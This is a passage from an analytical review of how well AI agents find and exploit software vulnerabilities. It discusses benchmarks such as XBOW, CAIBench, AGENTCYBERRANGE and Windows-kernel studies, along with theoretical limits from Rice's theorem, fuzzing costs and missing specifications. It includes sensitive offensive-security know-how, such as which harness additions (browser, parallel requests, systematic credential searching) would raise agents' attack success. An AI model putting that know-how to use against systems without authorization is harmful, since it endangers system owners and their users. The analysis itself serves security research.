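Bouchari and colleagues explain the failures by type of flaw. The types they discuss contain 11 tasks, the same number that the agents failed, so the agents probably failed every task of those types.

| Type of flaw | Tasks | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 3 | The agents had no browser |
| Blind SQL injection and command injection | 4 | The agents lost track during long exchanges |
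| Business logic | 3 | The agents looked for standard flaws instead of working out the application's rules |
| Race condition | 1 | The agents did not send requests at the same time |

Cross-site scripting means getting a website to run the attacker's script in another user's browser. To prove such a flaw in these tasks, an agent needs a browser that loads the page and runs the script. The planner recognized all three of these flaws, and the agents failed only at exploiting them. The harness therefore caused these three failures, as Bouchari and colleagues acknowledge.

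The race condition appears only when requests arrive at nearly the same moment, and Bouchari and colleagues say that their harness worked strictly one step at a time. A tool for simultaneous requests would be easy to add, but its absence may not fully explain the failure. The agents could already write and run Python programs, which can send several requests at once, and Claude Code could start parallel sub-agents but didn't infer that it needed to. If a browser and a tool for simultaneous requests were enough to solve all four of these tasks, the score would rise from 19 to 23 without any change to the model.

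The explanation for the injection failures is less convincing. In these tasks, an attacker inserts database or system commands into an input and may have to extract the answer piece by piece. Bouchari and colleagues say that the growing input filled the context window and disrupted the model's reasoning. But their planner recognized the flaw in 23 of the 30 tasks, and only four of those 23 then failed, three of them the cross-site scripting tasks. If the agents failed all 11 tasks in the table, the planner must have missed at least three of the four injection flaws, so most of these attempts went wrong before a long exchange could disrupt the model's reasoning.

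The planner relies on an initial exploration of the site. If that exploration never reaches the vulnerable page, even an excellent model will miss the flaw, so a missed flaw is not necessarily a fault in the model's reasoning.

The three business-logic failures are the best evidence for a deeper limit. The agents had the tools they needed, and one of the tasks was rated easy, but they searched for injections and faulty settings instead of working out what the application was supposed to allow. The same agents apparently solved all four tasks with insecure direct object references, the type of flaw in the clinic's invoice page. In one logged run, GPT-5 had confirmed by its ninth step that it could open other people's order receipts. So the agents could recognize a broken access rule in a familiar form but missed rules specific to one application's workflow. Three tasks are too few to show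 whether this weakness will last.

### Other agents on the same tasks

If 19 is a ceiling, other harnesses shouldn't exceed it on these tasks either. Bouchari and colleagues say they took all 30 from XBOW, the set of 104 web tasks on which Deng and colleagues tested PentestGPT v2. One task is labeled "xss31" in a log in their appendix, which doesn't match XBOW's numbering. The name may come from inside the website, because the same log shows the agent looking for a file called "xss31.css".

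PentestGPT v2 completed 91% of the 104 XBOW tasks in its best trial with Opus 4.5, the model that scored 19 of 30 in Claude Code. It therefore failed nine tasks. Even if all nine were among the 30, it solved at least 21 of them, including at least two that Bouchari and colleagues' agents had failed. If its failures were spread evenly over the set, it solved about 27. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because PentestGPT v2 had three trials and its designers reported the result. But it is strong evidence that 19 was not the limit for this model.

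GPT-5's results also vary more by harness than the Second Look study suggests. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran the model on all 104 tasks in three general coding tools, with no security features added. They ran each tool on the full set twice, with a $0.75 spending limit per task and a new secret string each time so that an agent could not repeat an old answer.

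| Harness with GPT-5 | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either pass | Solved in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 |

Codex solved 13 more tasks than OpenCode in the first pass. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. Codex also used about twice as many tokens, so part of its lead may come from extra computation within the same spending limit.

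Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, but only 59 were the same. The second pass added 11 new tasks, so equal scores don't necessarily show a limit. Dhakal and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did substantially better in the same harness.

Several companies and open projects now claim nearly perfect scores on XBOW. Narisetty and Kore (2026), in *Mako*, list three systems that work without the source code and solved 100, 101 and 103 of the 104 tasks. The system with 103 missed only one task, so it must have solved at least ten of the 11 that Bouchari and colleagues' agents failed to solve. Narisetty and Kore's own system, Mako, reportedly solved all 104, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively cheap model. In the same list, five human testers together solved 91.

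If Mako's result is correct, a language-model agent can solve all 11 tasks, so none of them marks a hard ceiling. Narisetty and Kore also argue, contrary to the Second Look study, that agents lack the right tools, not reasoning. They cite as evidence that Mako solved the hardest tasks in a median of two steps, compared with 7.5 for the easy ones.

A more likely reason for this odd pattern is that Mako's tools were tailored to the benchmark. Mako has about 180 tools, and roughly 50 of them were added or improved during the campaign on these same tasks. When the agent failed, a separate process that could use source code the agent never saw diagnosed the failure and produced a new tool. Much of the reasoning may therefore have happened while the tools were being made. Narisetty and Kore work for the company that sells Mako, and they withhold the tools and attack details for safety reasons,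 so outsiders can't check how general the tools are. Running the finished system on new tasks would show how much of its ability carries over.

### Lower scores on harder tests

Some claims of a ceiling depend on a drop in scores from easy tests to hard ones. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines existing and new tests of security knowledge and practical skill. The models scored around 70% to 89% on most of the knowledge questions. On practical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% of a basic set of CTF challenges but 46% of the harder Cybench set. GPT-5 had the best score in exercises on simulated networks, at 60%. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues infer "clear capability ceilings" and fundamental limitations in long chains of reasoning from this pattern.

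The pattern shows that some tests are harder than others, but not that scores on the harder ones have stopped rising. Other results suggest that the Cybench scores still had room to rise. GPT-5 solved 28% of the challenges in CAIBench, but nearly half in each of the two harnesses that Lin and colleagues tested. The two studies used slightly different sets of challenges, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

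CAIBench also includes contests in which two AI teams attack each other's servers while defending their own. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues say that the results expose a "fundamental reasoning threshold that current architectures cannot surpass". Their own model, alias1, won on two of ten servers against GPT-5, tied on four and lost on four. But a win rate only compares the two teams, and two excellent teams could tie as often as two poor ones. The logs are better evidence of weakness because they show few successful attacks and frequent failures of the defended services. But each match lasted only 20 minutes, so the agents may have run out of time.

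In the same study, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues say the harness plays a critical role. When complete agents competed on two servers, the team's own agent took an average of 69.6% of the points, and neither Claude Code nor Codex took more than 42.6%. These agents differed in both model and harness, so the result doesn't isolate the harness's effect, but the gap in scores does show that the agents had not converged on a common limit.

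### Real applications and simulated company networks

XBOW's tasks are small websites built as exercises, so near-perfect scores on them may not carry over to real software. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 15 real web applications, including WordPress and the online-shop software PrestaShop. The applications contain 110 listed flaws: 18 zero-days, 56 publicly known flaws and 36 that the researchers planted behind realistic workflows. The agents could not read the source code. An agent got credit only for a PoC that had a visible effect at the address of a listed flaw, such as reading a secret value from the database.

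Liu and colleagues tested the agents with three levels of information. In the basic version, an agent got only the application's address. In the second, it also got the addresses of the vulnerable pages or functions, and in the third, it got the type of each flaw as well. The table shows the share of the 110 flaws that the agents found, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Harness | Application address only | Vulnerable addresses given | Type of flaw also given |
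|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | Qwen Code | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Kimi-2.6 | Kimi Code | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

All six agents did badly in the basic version, but this doesn't establish another shared limit, because GPT-5.5's score doubled when it was given only the vulnerable addresses. In the basic version, it failed to reach many flaws that it could exploit once it knew where they were. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the start page and 11% of those six away.

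A harness could help with this by mapping the site before the attack. Only one of the six agents, GPT-5.5, visibly used a tool that searches for hidden addresses. Mapping would not fully solve the problem, because conventional web scanners have long had trouble reaching pages that appear only after a user logs in or places an order.

Even when given the vulnerable addresses, GPT-5.5 missed about two-thirds of the flaws, and knowing the type of flaw barely helped. This could reflect a real weakness in building exploits, but the step limit was also tight. Each run covered a whole application and stopped after 150 steps, or about 20 steps per flaw on average and only nine in the application with the most flaws. Results also varied greatly between runs. In the basic version, GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of the flaws per run, but 28.2% in at least one of its three runs. It also discovered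 a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular AI image generator, which didn't count toward its score because it was not on the list.

The second part of the benchmark tests how far an agent can spread through a simulated company network after breaking in. Its eight networks have 156 machines in total, most of them decoys or supporting services. All six agents failed on one attack path. After taking over the company's internal wiki, an agent had to find login details there, use them to open the code repository, and find a new flaw in another application's source code. The agents took over the wiki server but did not search it systematically for login details.

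Liu and colleagues then ran PentestGPT v2 on the failed cases with the same tools, prompt and budget. It also failed, for much the same reason, although its memory was designed to store and reuse passwords. They conclude that specialized orchestration does little to overcome the main bottlenecks. This is better evidence for a shared limit than most of the results above, because a very different harness failed at the same point. But the test covered only a few hand-picked network cases and none of the web applications.

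The missing behaviour, searching every captured machine for passwords before moving on, is also easy to describe. A harness could require this step, and testing that is the obvious next experiment. On these networks, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when the agents received hints such as known flaws and the location of leaked passwords. A map of the network alone raised it by less than one point. GPT-5.5 could therefore carry out many of the steps once it knew what to look for.

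### Business-logic flaws after the Second Look study

A deeper limit remains most plausible for business logic flaws. XBOW labels seven of its 104 tasks as business logic, including the kind that defeated Bouchari and colleagues' agents. A system that solved 103 tasks must have solved at least six of these seven. But each XBOW task is a small application with one planted flaw, and the agent is told that there is a secret string to find.

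*Discovery or Memorization?*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests business-logic flaws from real software. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) has 132 tasks in two versions: black-box, where the agent sees the application only from the outside, and grey-box, where a tester normally has some inside information. Three of the models ran in the simple harness mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Black-box | Grey-box | Overall |
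|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% | 17.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% | 4.5% |

These scores are much lower than those of same-generation agents on XBOW, so the difficulty that Bouchari and colleagues noticed in three tasks seems to be real. However, the three models share a harness and their scores still differ almost fourfold, which suggests that the model matters a great deal here.

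Together, the systems on the benchmark's main leaderboard solved 63 of the 132 tasks in at least one version, leaving 69 that none of them solved. GLM 5.2 alone solved 18 tasks in the black-box version and 28 in the grey-box version, compared with 41 and 58 for all the systems combined, so other systems found the flaw in many of the tasks it failed. The 69 unsolved tasks are more likely to reflect a model limit than the 11 XBOW tasks were, but agents could also have failed each one because they never reached the right part of the application, ran out of budget or had no way to learn what the owners intended.

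## Limits in principle: undecidability, missing specifications and the cost of search

Tasks that no agent has solved can't establish a limit on what agents can do, because the next agent may solve them. An argument from principle could establish one by showing that no agent can succeed, however good its model and harness. Three such arguments apply to vulnerability discovery, based on undecidability, the fact that code often doesn't record what its owners intended, and the rising cost of finding each new flaw.

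### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing showed, in effect, that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

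In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property that depends only on what a program does, provided that some programs have it and others lack it. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. One example is whether a stranger can ever obtain a patient's invoice.

The proof shows that a perfect vulnerability analyser would solve Turing's problem. Suppose an analyser V always stops and correctly labels every program "vulnerable" or "safe". To learn whether a program M stops on an input x, write a new program Q that does two things:

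1. It runs M on x and ignores the result.
2. It then sends any invoice to anyone who asks.

If M stops, Q reaches step 2 and is vulnerable. If M runs forever, Q never sends an invoice and is safe. V's label for Q therefore reveals whether M stops on x. Since this would work for every M and x, V can't exist. The same proof covers other properties if step 2 runs a program that has the property in question. (If a program that runs forever already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property.)

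The theorem rules out an analyser that always stops, is always right and handles every program, but it allows tools that give up one of these properties. For example, a tool that flags every program never misses a vulnerable one, and a tool that may answer "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a verdict. The theorem does not prevent an agent from finding 99% of the flaws in all existing software.

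The theorem even allows a search that would eventually trigger every crash a program can produce. The searcher would run a few inputs for a few steps, then more inputs for more steps, and so on, but in general it could never be sure that no crashes remained. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle an analyser could check every state. This is hopeless in practice because of the amount of computation required, not because of undecidability, since a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states.

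As far as anyone knows, people face the same limit. A program could test even numbers above 2 in turn and release the invoices if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. Deciding whether this program is vulnerable means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has remained unproven for more than 250 years.

Rice's theorem can't explain the gap between benchmark and field results, because it applies equally to both. Many benchmarks use old versions of the same projects that agents search in the field. Undecidability also doesn't explain why individual models missed vulnerabilities in Conduit, since other models found them.

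*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) goes further, citing an argument by Spring and Illari, based on the halting problem and Rice's theorem, that undiscovered vulnerabilities are "essentially unlimited in practice". Rice's theorem means that there is no general method for proving a program free of flaws. This is true however many flaws a program has, so it doesn't imply that undiscovered vulnerabilities are unlimited. The paper also gives an example program built to contain infinitely many vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show that ordinary software resembles it.

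### Identical code, different verdicts

In software testing, an oracle is anything that distinguishes a correct result from an incorrect one. The oracle problem is that a tester often has no reliable oracle. This problem hardly arises for memory errors. No program should write past the end of a buffer, so AddressSanitizer can act as an oracle for almost any C program. No comparable tool can determine who should be able to read an invoice, because the rules for access differ between applications.

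Suppose two clinics install the same software, which lets patients open the invoices of anyone registered at the same address. The first clinic treats families and wants parents to see and pay their children's bills, so the rule is a useful feature. The second is in a university town, where the rule is a serious vulnerability because it lets students read their flatmates' medical bills. An agent that sees only the code, and always gives the same answer for the same code, must be wrong about one of the clinics.

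This is a hard limit for agents that see only the code, and a stronger model would not overcome it. If an agent finds 100 rules of this kind and the owners consider 30 of them mistakes, it can report all 100 with 30% precision. If it reports 50 at random, precision stays at about 30% and recall falls to about 50%. A human auditor who had only the code would do no better.

Even a crash can be intentional. Windows halts the whole computer when its kernel, the core of the operating system, detects certain serious errors. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not count these halts as vulnerabilities. V8's developers have also closed some reports from Big Sleep and Fuzzilli as intended behaviour, though Groß does not say how many.

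### What documents, tests and maintainers can supply

A detailed written standard can serve as an oracle even when nothing crashes. JavaScript has one, and agents have used their knowledge of the language to find logic errors. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a system built around Claude Opus 4.6 that starts from an old bug, works out its cause and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. It found a case where Firefox's JavaScript engine returned the wrong value for the number of arguments passed to a function, which the developers have since fixed.

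Most business applications have no such standard. Companies can give agents access to internal wikis, design documents and issue trackers, but Czarniak (2026) warns in *Demystifying AI Exploits* that these are often outdated, contradictory or incomplete. He adds that when an attack on a business rule has no clear effect, the agent can't reliably tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the attack was badly built. Czarniak writes from consulting experience at Mandiant and gives no measurements of how often this happens.

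Tests can record precisely what a developer intended, for example that the server must refuse a stranger's request for an invoice, but a developer who forgot the check may well have forgotten the test too. The rest of the code also provides clues to what was intended, such as the ownership check on the clinic's appointments page, but these are specific to one application. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that authorization errors and broken business rules often have no code pattern that a tool could reuse elsewhere.

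An experiment on ordinary bugs suggests that documentation helps less than one might hope. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find bugs in 20 open-source projects and gave them a summary of each project's purpose, public functions and supported inputs. They compared the reports with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. The best run found 20.8% of these bugs. A panel of language models confirmed as correct 84% of a sample of the reports that matched none of these bugs.

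The agents and maintainers tended to find different kinds of bug. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. A missing case for a supported kind of input made up 7.7% of the agents' findings and 18.0% of the fixes. The agents leaned towards mistakes visible in the code itself, and the maintainers towards things the software was supposed to do but didn't. Maintainers probably learn about many of these omissions from users' complaints, which the agents did not have.

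The most direct remedy for a missing specification is to ask the software's owner. A clinic manager could answer "Should people at the same address see each other's invoices?" in a minute, and the answer would supply the missing rule. An agent could ask only when the answer determines whether a flaw exists. This would still take time from overloaded maintainers, and some owners will never have considered the question, so there will be no intention for a person or an agent to discover.

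Missing specifications could explain part of the gap for web and business applications, but they explain very little of it for memory errors. Whoever builds a benchmark has already decided what the software should do, by planting a flaw or by accepting the maintainers' repair as correct, while an agent in the field has to find out. Missing specifications plausibly contribute to the agents' poor results on business-logic flaws, but those results don't show how often the necessary information was absent.

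### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

Even when a flaw is unmistakable, finding it may take too much computation. In the best-known study of this problem, *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs and estimated how the results would have changed with more machines. They assumed that twice as many machines produce twice as many inputs per minute, with no time lost to coordination.

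More machines found the same flaws proportionally faster. Using 512 machines instead of one cut the time needed to produce 166 crashes from almost six hours to less than a minute. New flaws were much harder to find, because each doubling of the machines added only about the same number of new flaws, so the number of machines required grew exponentially.

Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which at the time ran its fuzzers on 25,000 machines. Suppose a month of fuzzing on these machines finds nothing new, but a month on 2.5 million machines finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find the next five in a month, and about 25 billion to find five more after that.

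A simple model explains the pattern. If a random input triggers flaw $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of flaws found after $n$ inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose a program has five flaws, and the chance that a single input triggers them is 1 in 1,000 for the first, 1 in 10,000 for the second and so on, down to 1 in 10 million. On average, the fuzzer should find 1.7 of them after 10,000 inputs, 2.7 after 100,000 and 3.7 after a million. Each extra flaw takes ten times as many inputs because it is ten times as hard to trigger as the one before.

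*UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines can speed up fuzzing more than proportionally, and suggests that the law may not hold as a result. Such a speedup would reduce the number of machines needed to find new flaws, but it need not change the basic pattern. If ten machines did the work of 15, and 100 did the work of 225, each new flaw would still require multiplying the number of machines.

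Unlike Rice's theorem, the rising difficulty of search implies that the same agent will do worse on current software than on benchmarks, because benchmarks are built from flaws that somebody has already found, while the flaws left in current software are harder to find. This difficulty doesn't set a fixed limit on what agents can find, because a better agent can find the same flaw with less effort. People also need increasing effort to find the remaining flaws.

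### Yield per run and per token

Fuzzers generate inputs largely at random, whereas an agent can reason about what to try next and remember what has failed. Repeated independent runs of an agent should behave more like fuzzing than one long run does, because each new run starts with no memory of what earlier runs tried.

Repeated runs show diminishing returns. In *PROBE*, five runs of GPT-5.6 Luna produced 5,689 distinct findings, and ten runs produced 7,472, or 31% more for twice the work. According to the statistical model that Paina and colleagues fitted to these runs, the total eventually grows in proportion to the number of runs raised to the power 0.29. Doubling the findings would then take about 11 times as many runs. The fuzzers scale even less well, because multiplying the number of machines by a given factor adds only a fixed number of flaws.

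A fixed codebase contains a finite number of bugs, so if an agent keeps reporting new findings, most of them must eventually be false. If the code has $U$ real bugs and the agent has produced $K$ distinct findings, at least a fraction $1 - U/K$ of the findings are false. With 5,000 real bugs and 20,000 findings, that is at least 75%. Five runs of the model Muse Spark 1.3 produced roughly twice as many distinct findings as one run, but recall of the maintainers' bugs rose from 15.9% to 26.7%.

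Repetition also adds little for flaws that are easy to recognize. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran the same scans of JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 findings that matched Snyk's own static analyser, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the other 161 appeared only once. Those 80 may be false alarms or flaws that the analyser missed. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reported less noise. After four passes and a checking stage, its agents produced only three or four distinct findings per known vulnerability they rediscovered, but the benchmark specified which files to examine.

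Long runs are less predictable. Kim and colleagues had seven models search 12 parts of the Windows kernel, without source code, for flaws that an ordinary user could trigger. Each model could write up to three million tokens per target, and a separate system replayed the models' PoCs on fresh machines. The table shows how many new flaws three of the models found with each successive million tokens per target.

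| Model | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

If the fuzzing law applied here, the third million tokens would produce about 58% as many new flaws as the second, because going from two million to three is 0.58 of a doubling. The number of new flaws found by Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell even faster, although the counts are very small. Grok 4.7 kept submitting reports, but only one of its last 12 described a new flaw. GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, found almost twice as many flaws in the third million as in the second.

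That increase may be partly luck. Each model searched each target once, and 99 of GPT-6 Sol's 116 flaws were in three drivers that read disk images. Kim and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they ran GPT-6 Sol three times with each of three disassemblers, tools that make a compiled program more readable. With Ghidra, it averaged 46 flaws in the first million tokens and 24 in the second, but with Binary Ninja it averaged 41 and then 46. Binary Ninja's advantage could still come from the choice of targets, but the results suggest that the harness affects how quickly returns diminish. The exponential law therefore does not reliably predict what a strong agent can find in one long run, at least at budgets of this size.

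### Exhausted searchers and exhausted code

Suppose an agent finds 30 flaws in a program in its first month, 10 in the second and 3 in the third. The decline may be due to depletion, if the program had 45 flaws and only two remain. But the monthly counts would be the same if the program had 500 flaws, most of them of a kind this agent can't recognize, and a different searcher could then still find hundreds. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the second case. In its scenarios, any one approach finds flaws more and more slowly, but more creative approaches keep finding them.

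*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library. The scans produced 243 distinct findings, and the number of new ones fell quickly with each scan. A statistical method estimated that this scanner could never reach more than 302. The 243 findings are about 80% of that total, but this percentage can be a misleading measure of how complete the search was.

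But the scans covered an old version of Pillow with 21 vulnerabilities that its developers later fixed, and only five of these reached the agent. The rules and filters that choose code for the agent to examine missed the other 16, so repeating the scan would not have found them. Eight of the 16 were missed because no rule covered that type of flaw.

The V8 engine is a better place to look for depletion, because fuzzers and agents have searched it intensively. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in one of V8's compilers, which stored a count in a field too small to hold it. AFuzz later found the same mistake in a different V8 compiler. In about a month in early 2026, AFuzz reported 40 bugs in V8. Three were duplicates, and four earned bounties totalling $35,000. V8 had clearly not run out of bugs, even ones that resembled known mistakes.

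Google's later figures for V8 are less informative on this point. Because Big Sleep and Fuzzilli concentrate on newly added code, a steady yield could mean either that V8 has many old flaws or that its developers keep adding new ones.

An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence that code is free of bugs. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that AFuzz had found and repeated each successful search five times. The most thorough version of AFuzz found 15 of the bugs again at least once, but only 32 of the 105 attempts succeeded. Similarly, in 77 of 110 Windows cases in which a model found a flaw that survived later updates, another model had already read the faulty function and never reported a flaw in it.

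The same study provides good evidence against depletion in Windows. The agents searched a version from December 2025, and their PoCs for 146 distinct defects still crashed a version released nine months later. Microsoft kept fixing these components during that time, and Kim and colleagues identified 228 vulnerabilities in the December version that security updates fixed. Many of the surviving defects may matter little to attackers, since the study also counts flaws that only crash the computer.

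Some older studies suggest that a project's supply of vulnerabilities can be depleted. *Vulnerability Abundance* describes research by Ozment and Schechter on the operating system OpenBSD, where reports of vulnerabilities in the original code declined significantly over seven and a half years. The 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD shows that the supply had not run out, although one flaw doesn't show that many remain. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) found 4,908 bugs in 675 Ubuntu programs in three days, but skipped the projects covered by OSS-Fuzz because new bugs there seemed highly unlikely. That may have been a reasonable guess about a few more days of fuzzing, but the study didn't test it, and the flaws found by hand in GStreamer show that flaws can remain after long fuzzing.

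A proper test would freeze one version of a program, fix every flaw each search finds, and then bring in new searchers that work differently. If all of them found less and less, the code itself would be running out of flaws. None of these studies runs such a test. If depletion occurs, agents will find fewer flaws in well-maintained software while their benchmark scores stay high, and the gap will widen because the software has become safer.
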